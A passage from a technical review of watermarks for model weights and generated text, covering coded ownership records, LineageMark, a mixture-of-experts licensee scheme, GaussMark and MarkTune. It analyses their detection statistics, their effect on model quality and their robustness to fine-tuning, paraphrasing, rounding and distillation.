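Fine-tuning is unlikely to have caused these errors. To raise the error rate to 3%, it would have to lower the margin from 6 to 1.9, which would take random changes about three times as large as the weights. The official fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B in the worked example changed each weight by only about 0.0018. Changes large enough to cause the errors would have wrecked the model and lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, which hardly moved.

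Interference between the codes explains the results better. If R were about 2,500, the other 639 codes would produce a 3% error rate before any fine-tuning. If R were 5,000, the rate would be 0.6%, and the decoder would succeed in about 99 of 100 attempts. A selection of several thousand weights would therefore explain a few raw errors, a steady signal-to-noise ratio and full recovery of the record. This is only an inference, since the paper does not state R.

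A better decoder could also narrow the gap. The owner knows that 319 of the 447 message bits are zeros and can correct any errors among them before decoding. The BCH code then only has to correct errors in the 128 bits of the record and the 64 check bits. Seven errors in these 192 bits is a rate of 3.6%, above the reported bound. Even so, at a true rate of 3%, more than seven errors would occur in about 22% of attempts. The published procedure omits this step and passes the received bits straight to the decoder.

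Anyone with the marked model could subtract the original weights before reading the message. With R = 2,500, this would raise the margin only from 1.9 to 2.0, because the interference between codes would remain. With R above 100,000, it would raise the margin from about 6 to 12 or more. The owner could also solve for all 640 bits together, as in the worked example. With R = 2,500, that would raise the blind margin to about 5.2 and eliminate practically all the errors.

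The argument would have been sound with a different code. Han lists a BCH code of the same length, 511, with 130 message bits, which is enough for the record. It corrects up to 55 errors, or 10.8% of the bits, so at a raw error rate of 3% it would practically never fail. It would also allow a fainter mark. With γ = 2σ/√R and enough weights, about 12 of the 511 bits would be wrong, which the code could easily correct, and the expected harm to the model would be less than a ninth as great.

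The appended zeros do prevent false alarms. If the bits read from an unmarked model behave like coin tosses, about one reading in 10,000 will lie within seven errors of some codeword. But the decoded message must also end in 319 zeros, which reduces the probability of a false alarm to about one in 10¹⁰⁰. The 130-bit code would not need this protection, because a chance reading would pass less than once in 10⁴⁰ tests.

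### What the test leaves out

Brown and colleagues marked one matrix and assumed that other matrices would behave similarly. The full scheme would mark every layer, and the harm to the model would add up. They report no accuracy or loss for the marked model, so the test does not show how close the gain is to the maximum the model could tolerate.

The fine-tuning was short, but at a blind margin near 6, even longer ordinary fine-tuning is an easy test, as in the worked example. Compression would be a more relevant test, because the paper is about thieves who shrink a model to smuggle it out faster. Keeping only the sign of each weight would leave a margin of about 4.8 if R is large, by the worked example's calculation for rounding. The paper does not test whether the record survives the paper's own compression method, which is more elaborate.

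It also does not test deliberate removal. Rotating the attention layers would not change this matrix, but a thief could reorder the hidden neurons that feed into it. The developer would then have to match the neurons to a stored copy before reading the record. If only one layer carries the mark, a thief who knew which one could also replace that layer and retrain the model around the new one.

A slow theft is also harder to trace if the server changes the record while the weights are being copied. If the intruder copies half the selected weights before a change and half after it, each record is in only half of the copied weights, and its margin falls from 6 to about 3. If the copy is split equally among three records, the margin falls to 2, where 2.3% of the bits are wrong and this BCH code would usually fail. The developer could avoid this by reading each part of the layer separately, but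 would first have to find where each part begins.

### Later tests in language models

*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested a similar mark by increasing fine-tuning until the mark began to fail. The scheme also reads each bit blindly from the sign of a correlation with secret +1s and −1s, but it chooses the embedding strength differently. It computes the correlation in the unmarked weights and changes them only if the result falls short of a fixed target. This is a form of host-aware embedding, so the mark can be fainter. The scheme stores copies of each bit in several matrices and adds up their results when reading it.

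They built chains of models in which each contributor fine-tuned all the weights and then added a 32-bit mark. In models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, every mark remained perfectly readable through three rounds. The average score of the smallest model on three general tests went from 47.5% to 47.3%. A separate test raised the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|
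| 0.000001 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 90.6% |
| 0.001 | 81.3% |
| 0.01 | 78.1% |

Brown and colleagues recovered their record at 0.001, where this mark had lost six of its 32 bits. The comparison is loose because the models and the amount of training differ, but it fits the theory. A mark that cancels the host interference needs less strength to be readable right after embedding, and it has less margin when the weights change. This mark also lost about 9% of its bits when the weights were rounded to four bits, though such rounding should barely affect a blind mark with a margin of 6.

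Zhang and colleagues accept a 32-bit mark if at least 75% of its bits match. They tried 50 wrong keys on each of four marks, and one of the 200 trials passed. By chance, a wrong key would match at least 24 of the 32 bits in about one trial in 285. ELLMark, an earlier scheme for language models, accepted wrong keys in 88% of 200 trials at the same threshold. A high share of matching bits is therefore weak evidence until someone has also tried wrong keys.

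In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) test larger models and a different type of pattern. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. The owner trains a bank of small weight changes, each of which makes the model send tokens to particular experts when a secret phrase appears. Every customer's copy contains a different combination of these changes, which the owner can add without further training.

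The owner can read the combination by finding which stored changes best account for the suspect model's attention weights. Changes that were present had coefficients above 0.9998, while absent ones had coefficients near 0.0001. This method identified every copy in trials with up to 10,000 customers. It also worked after two of three rounding methods reduced the weights to two bits, although the models were unusable at that precision.

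The patterns in this bank are meant to affect the model's behaviour, and they seem to reduce its accuracy, which a random code might avoid. The marked models kept 96.9% of their original accuracy on average across four kinds of task. One model, Moonlight, fell from 55.8% to 49.9% on programming problems.

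## GaussMark and MarkTune: detecting a weight pattern from generated text

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) showed that an owner who has the key and a copy of the original model can detect a random pattern in the weights from generated text. The owner can therefore test whether the model wrote a page of text without correlating the key with the weights, which isn't possible when the text is all they have to examine.

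The owner adds a secret vector ξ to one weight matrix. Each entry of ξ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_ξ. The marked model generates text in the usual way and at the usual speed. The pattern shows only whether a text came from a model marked with ξ. It carries no message, unlike the 128-bit record in the previous section.

### Correlating the key with a gradient

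To test a text, the owner computes the gradient g of its log-probability under the original model. The gradient has one entry for each marked weight, which gives the rate at which the log-probability would rise if that weight rose. Moving the weights by ξ makes some texts more likely and others less likely. The marked model therefore tends to write texts whose gradients point in the direction of ξ. The test statistic measures this tendency:

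ψ = ξ·g / (σ_ξ‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. For example, take three weights with σ_ξ = 0.01, ξ = (0.02, −0.01, −0.005) and g = (2, −1, 2). The dot product is 0.04 and the length of g is 3, so ψ is 0.04/0.03, or 1.33. A standard normal variable exceeds that about 9% of the time, so this text would be weak evidence.

To find the false alarm rate, suppose that a person, the original model or an unrelated model wrote the text without any influence from the key. Then g is independent of ξ and can be treated as a fixed list of numbers, so ξ·g is a sum of independent normal variables with variances σ_ξ²gⱼ². This sum is normal with variance σ_ξ²‖g‖², so ψ is exactly standard normal. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false alarm rate of one in 100, and a threshold of 3.72 gives one in 10,000.

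However, the exact rate is an average over keys, and an owner uses the same key for many texts. If the gradients of human texts share a common direction and the key lines up with it, that key will produce more false alarms than the formula gives. The owner can check for this by running the test on a large collection of human writing. In *MarkTune*, a sequel to GaussMark, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) tested marked text with ten wrong keys at a nominal rate of 1%. The measured rates were between 0.8% and 1.4%, which is within ordinary sampling variation.

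Block and colleagues derived the statistic from the likelihood ratio, the best test between two known distributions. For a small ξ, the log-probability of a text is higher under the marked model than under the original by about ξ·g. Testing the ratio directly would require a threshold that depends on who else might have written the text. Dividing by σ_ξ‖g‖ gives one threshold for every author, but makes the test somewhat less sensitive when gradient lengths vary from text to text.

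### Detectability and the change in output

The noise in ψ has a standard deviation of 1, so the expected value of ψ for marked text is the detection margin d. To find d, let F be the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ over texts from the original model. Its trace, tr(F), is the average squared length of the gradient.

Over the original model's own texts, g averages zero. The marked model multiplies the probability of each text by about 1 + ξ·g, which shifts the average gradient from zero to Fξ. The average of ξ·g is then ξᵀFξ. Since the entries of ξ are random and independent, only the diagonal of F matters on average, as with the Hessian in the worked example, and ξᵀFξ is about σ_ξ²·tr(F). Dividing by σ_ξ and by the typical gradient length, √tr(F), gives

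d ≈ σ_ξ√tr(F).

The same matrix determines how much the output changes. To second order, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the marked and original models' texts is

D ≈ ½ξᵀFξ ≈ ½σ_ξ²·tr(F).

Combining the two gives d² ≈ 2D. A more detectable mark therefore requires a larger change in output, whichever layer carries it.

The same relation holds if a model often chooses between two equally likely words and the mark raises the chance of one of them to 55%. The divergence is 0.005 per choice, in the natural-logarithm units used for the loss. After 2,500 choices the total divergence is 12.5, so d should be 5. Counting the favored word gives the same answer, because the expected excess is 125 words and the standard deviation of the count is 25, a ratio of 5.

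Divergence accumulates from token to token, so the margin grows with the square root of the text's length. Zhao and colleagues measured how often they could detect marked text of different lengths at a false alarm rate of 1%, using a model trained with MarkTune:

| Tokens | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts detected | 41.4% | 73.6% | 96.4% | 98.6% | 99.0% |

If ψ also has a standard deviation of 1 for marked text, the first three rates imply margins of 2.1, 3.0 and 4.1, which grow roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. Beyond 200 tokens, the rates rise more slowly than that growth would predict.

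### Why the weights reveal more than the text

Someone with access to the weights can read the message without any change in the model's output. In the worked example, the 100-bit message raised the loss by about 0.00004 per token, and the owner could read every bit with a margin of 5. For a well-trained model, the rise in loss is roughly the divergence per token. Someone who had the full key and the generated text, but not the weights, would therefore need about 300,000 tokens to detect the pattern with the same margin.

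GaussMark needs a much stronger pattern. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B, the noise in the marked matrix was as large as the weights, a relative perturbation ρ of 100%. The median statistic for 200 tokens was about 3.7. That matrix has more than 10 million weights, so correlating them directly with ξ would give a margin of over 3,000.

Such a strong pattern is also easier to notice. At ρ = 100%, the marked weights spread about 1.4 times as widely as before, so an attacker could look for a matrix whose weights are more spread out than those of its neighbours. Anyone who has the original model can also subtract it from the marked one and recover ξ, so an owner who publishes a marked model has to keep the original private.

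### GaussMark in three language models

Block and colleagues tested three models, using the openings of 1,000 news articles as prompts and three random keys per model. They marked either an up-projection, which feeds a block of hidden neurons, or the down-projection that follows it. The marked matrices have about 58 million weights in the two larger models and 25 million in Phi3.5-Mini.

In each pair of figures below, the unmarked model comes first. SuperGLUE tests language understanding and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o preferred the marked model's answer to the unmarked model's.

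| Model | Marked matrix | σ_ξ | SuperGLUE | GSM8K | Win rate | Loss on news text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Up, layer 20 | 0.003 | 68.4%, 70.3% | 42.9%, 43.2% | 50% | 1.920, 1.939 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Up, layer 28 | 0.017 | 70.1%, 70.9% | 63.0%, 61.1% | 45% | 2.171, 2.233 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | Down, layer 20 | 0.032 | 64.5%, 64.9% | 84.2%, 85.5% | 49% | 2.140, 2.162 |

The differences on SuperGLUE and GSM8K could be due to chance. But Block and colleagues used these benchmarks to choose the layer and the noise level, so the scores probably understate the mark's harm a little. They also call the difference in loss negligible, which is doubtful for Llama, whose loss rose by 0.062 on the same texts, equivalent to a 6% rise in perplexity. By the rule above, a change that large is enough for a margin of about 5 with 200 tokens.

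Detection improved with text length in all three models. Phi was the hardest to mark. It is trained to follow instructions, and its next-word probabilities are concentrated on fewer words, so its gradients carry less information. If a model gives every word it generates a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and the mark can't be detected. Testing 1,000 tokens took less than a second because the test needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model.

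Their search over noise levels can be used to check the formula for d. The table shows the median p-value for Phi's layer-20 down-projection. This is the probability that unmarked text would score as high as the typical marked text. The third row gives the corresponding values of ψ, and the fourth gives the first of these scaled up in proportion to σ_ξ.

| Noise variance (σ_ξ²) | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
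|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median p-value | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.0002 |
| Equivalent ψ | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| In proportion to σ_ξ | 0.46 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| GSM8K | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 85.5% |

As the noise increases, the statistic grows almost in proportion at first, then more slowly, and can eventually shrink. In Llama's layer-10 gate projection, another matrix feeding the hidden neurons, the median p-value rose from 0.0007 to 0.0017 when the noise variance increased from 0.0003 to 0.001. Block and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation has failed at the larger variance.

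Detectability and harm depend heavily on the layer, not just the noise level. In Phi's layer-31 down-projection, a variance of 0.00003 gave a median p-value of 0.0001. It took 33 times that variance to reach about the same p-value in layer 20. The output is more sensitive to layer 31, so tr(F) is larger there, but so is the risk of damaging the model. In Llama's layer-31 down-projection, a variance of 0.0003 cut the GSM8K score to 12%, although the same variance did little damage in the layer chosen for the watermark.

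### Edited text and missing prompts

The gradient depends on the prompt as well as the answer, and the owner rarely knows the prompt. Block and colleagues replaced or deleted parts of the prompt and found little effect beyond that of having less text to test. A wrong or missing prompt doesn't change the false alarm rate, because the argument for that rate holds for any vector the owner computes without using the key.

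GaussMark was compared with a green-list watermark, which leaves the weights unchanged. At each step, the green-list method secretly favours a random part of the vocabulary, and the owner later counts the favoured words in the text. At its weaker setting, it was about as detectable as GaussMark. At its stronger setting, it was more detectable, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 42% to 44% of the time.

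The green-list marks withstood random insertions, deletions and substitutions better than GaussMark. The results were closer after translation into French and back. The probability that a marked text then scored higher than an unmarked one (0.5 by chance) was 0.80 for GaussMark on Llama, 0.73 on Mistral and 0.72 on Phi. It was 0.72, 0.70 and 0.73 for the weaker green-list setting, and about 0.86 on all three models for the stronger one.

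Green-list watermarks usually use the preceding words to choose which words to favour, which is a problem for diffusion language models because they fill in words in any order. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, adapted the green-list method by averaging over the words that might still appear, and included GaussMark among their baselines. On texts from LLaDA-8B with an average length of 275 tokens, their method detected 99% at a false alarm rate of 1%. It raised the logarithm of perplexity from 1.56 to 1.90 and lowered GPT-4's rating of the answers from 8.95 to 8.43. GaussMark does not depend on word order, but its test needs the gradient of a text's log-probability, which a diffusion model can usually only approximate.

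### Keeping noise out of the main directions

Block and colleagues also tried a low-rank variant. They split the matrix into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much they contribute to it, and added noise to all but the strongest 512 or 1,024.

This lets the model tolerate more noise. In Phi's layer-31 down-projection with a variance of 0.0003, protecting 1,024 directions raised the GSM8K score from 77.0% to 84.6%. But it made the mark harder to detect, as expected from the formula for d, because less of F contributes to the statistic. Restricting the pattern is an improvement only if the changes it avoids would harm quality more than they help detection.

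The evidence for such an improvement is mixed. With the selected settings, the variant had a lower loss on news text than the ordinary method for Llama (2.190 versus 2.233), but practically the same loss for the other two models. The variant was also less robust to edits.

### MarkTune: training a less harmful mark

MarkTune starts from a weaker GaussMark pattern, then trains the model to write text with a higher ψ. Zhao and colleagues used noise 0.6 times the size of the weights for Qwen3-4B and 0.8 times for Llama2-7B, compared with 1.0 and 1.2 for GaussMark alone.

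At each training step, the model writes eight continuations of every prompt. The program computes the score ψ for each, using the original model and the secret key, and compares it with the average of the eight. Training makes the continuations with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. A second term in the objective penalises the model for predicting human-written text badly. Training took about 8 hours for Qwen and 13.5 hours for Llama on four H200 processors.

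Penalising distance from the original model instead, as reward-based training methods often do, would gain little here. If ψ is standard normal over the original model's texts, raising its average to d requires a divergence of at least ½d², and GaussMark already comes close to this minimum while the noise is small. MarkTune therefore cannot make a mark equally detectable with much less change in output, and can only try to make changes that do less harm to the text.

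An experiment with Qwen supports this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues penalised distance from the original model, they detected 79.6% of texts, compared with 78.8% for GaussMark, at about the same quality. When they based the penalty on human text instead, they detected 96.4%, at slightly better quality.

MarkTune also includes a theoretical argument that, near the best possible model of human text, a small step of the right kind raises ψ in proportion to its size, while the loss rises only with the square of its size. The same is true of GaussMark's random noise, however, so MarkTune's advantage must come from the choice of direction.

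The table gives the results for continuing news articles by 200 tokens, at a false alarm rate of 1%. A larger model of the same family measured the perplexity of the generated text. SynthID is Google's watermark, which changes how the program draws each word.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: detected | Qwen3-4B: perplexity | Llama2-7B: detected | Llama2-7B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 1% | 4.92 | 1% | 6.55 |
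| GaussMark | 78.8% | 5.16 | 71.2% | 6.78 |
| MarkTune | 96.4% | 5.04 | 98.2% | 6.75 |
| SynthID | 98.6% | 5.05 | 99.4% | 6.73 |
| Green list, stronger setting | 99.8% | 6.65 | 99.6% | 8.14 |

MarkTune almost matches SynthID here, and a user who downloads the model can't disable it by changing the code that samples words. MarkTune improves detection over GaussMark more consistently than it improves quality. When Llama answered questions, detection rose from 62.2% to 93.0%, but perplexity also rose slightly, from 8.13 to 8.19. At a stricter false alarm rate of one in 10,000, Zhao and colleagues detected 80.0% of Qwen's news texts with MarkTune and 48.4% with GaussMark.

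The initial noise mattered. Training the unmarked Qwen model directly for a high ψ gave 95.2% detection, but the text became repetitive and its perplexity rose to 6.21. A stronger penalty restored the quality but lowered detection to 81.2%.

### Paraphrasing, fine-tuning and distillation

The next table shows how many of Qwen's marked news texts Zhao and colleagues could still detect after editing, again at a false alarm rate of 1%.

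| Edit | GaussMark | MarkTune | SynthID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of words deleted | 37% | 48% | 89% |
| 20% of words replaced by synonyms | 38% | 55% | 85% |
| Light paraphrase | 44% | 85% | 58% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 14% | 25% | 7% |
| Translation into French and back | 57% | 86% | 82% |

Deleting a fifth of the words at random weakened MarkTune's mark more than a paraphrase that changed 44% of the tokens. One likely reason is that random deletions leave broken sentences, to which the original model assigns very low probability. Low-probability words have large gradients, so they increase ‖g‖ without increasing the correlation with the key. Paraphrasing keeps the text fluent, and someone trying to hide a text's origin would be more likely to paraphrase it than to delete words at random.

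To test changes to the model itself, they fine-tuned the marked Qwen model with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. Detection fell from 96.4% to 89.2% after 300 steps, 78.4% after 900 and 73.0% after 1,500. They tested fine-tuning of all the weights on a strong GaussMark pattern, with noise 1.6 times the size of the weights, but not on the finished MarkTune model. Detection of the GaussMark pattern fell from 97.0% to 72.6% in 1,000 steps.

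Fine-tuning is a greater threat to a mark detected from text than to one read from the weights. Further training on ordinary text corrects the changes in output that the noise caused, which the text detector relies on. The weights need to move only slightly for this to happen, so correlating them directly with ξ should still find the pattern easily.

Rounding also affected the text detector more than it affected reading the weights. MarkTune's detection rate fell to 75.4% after 8-bit rounding, while in the worked example even 4-bit rounding barely reduced the margin. The detection rate was 83.8% after pruning 20% of the weights and 58.4% after averaging the model with another. If the other model had no mark, averaging would halve the pattern and lower the median statistic from about 4.7 to 2.35, almost exactly the threshold, so about half the texts should pass.

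The mark remained detectable after distillation, whereas distillation erased the mark completely in Uchida and colleagues' experiment. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked copy of Llama2-7B to imitate the word probabilities of the marked one. They could detect the mark in 91.6% of the copy's texts, compared with 98.2% for the marked model, because the copy had learned the changes in output. The copy started from the same original weights, and Zhao and colleagues did not test a smaller model or one with a different design.
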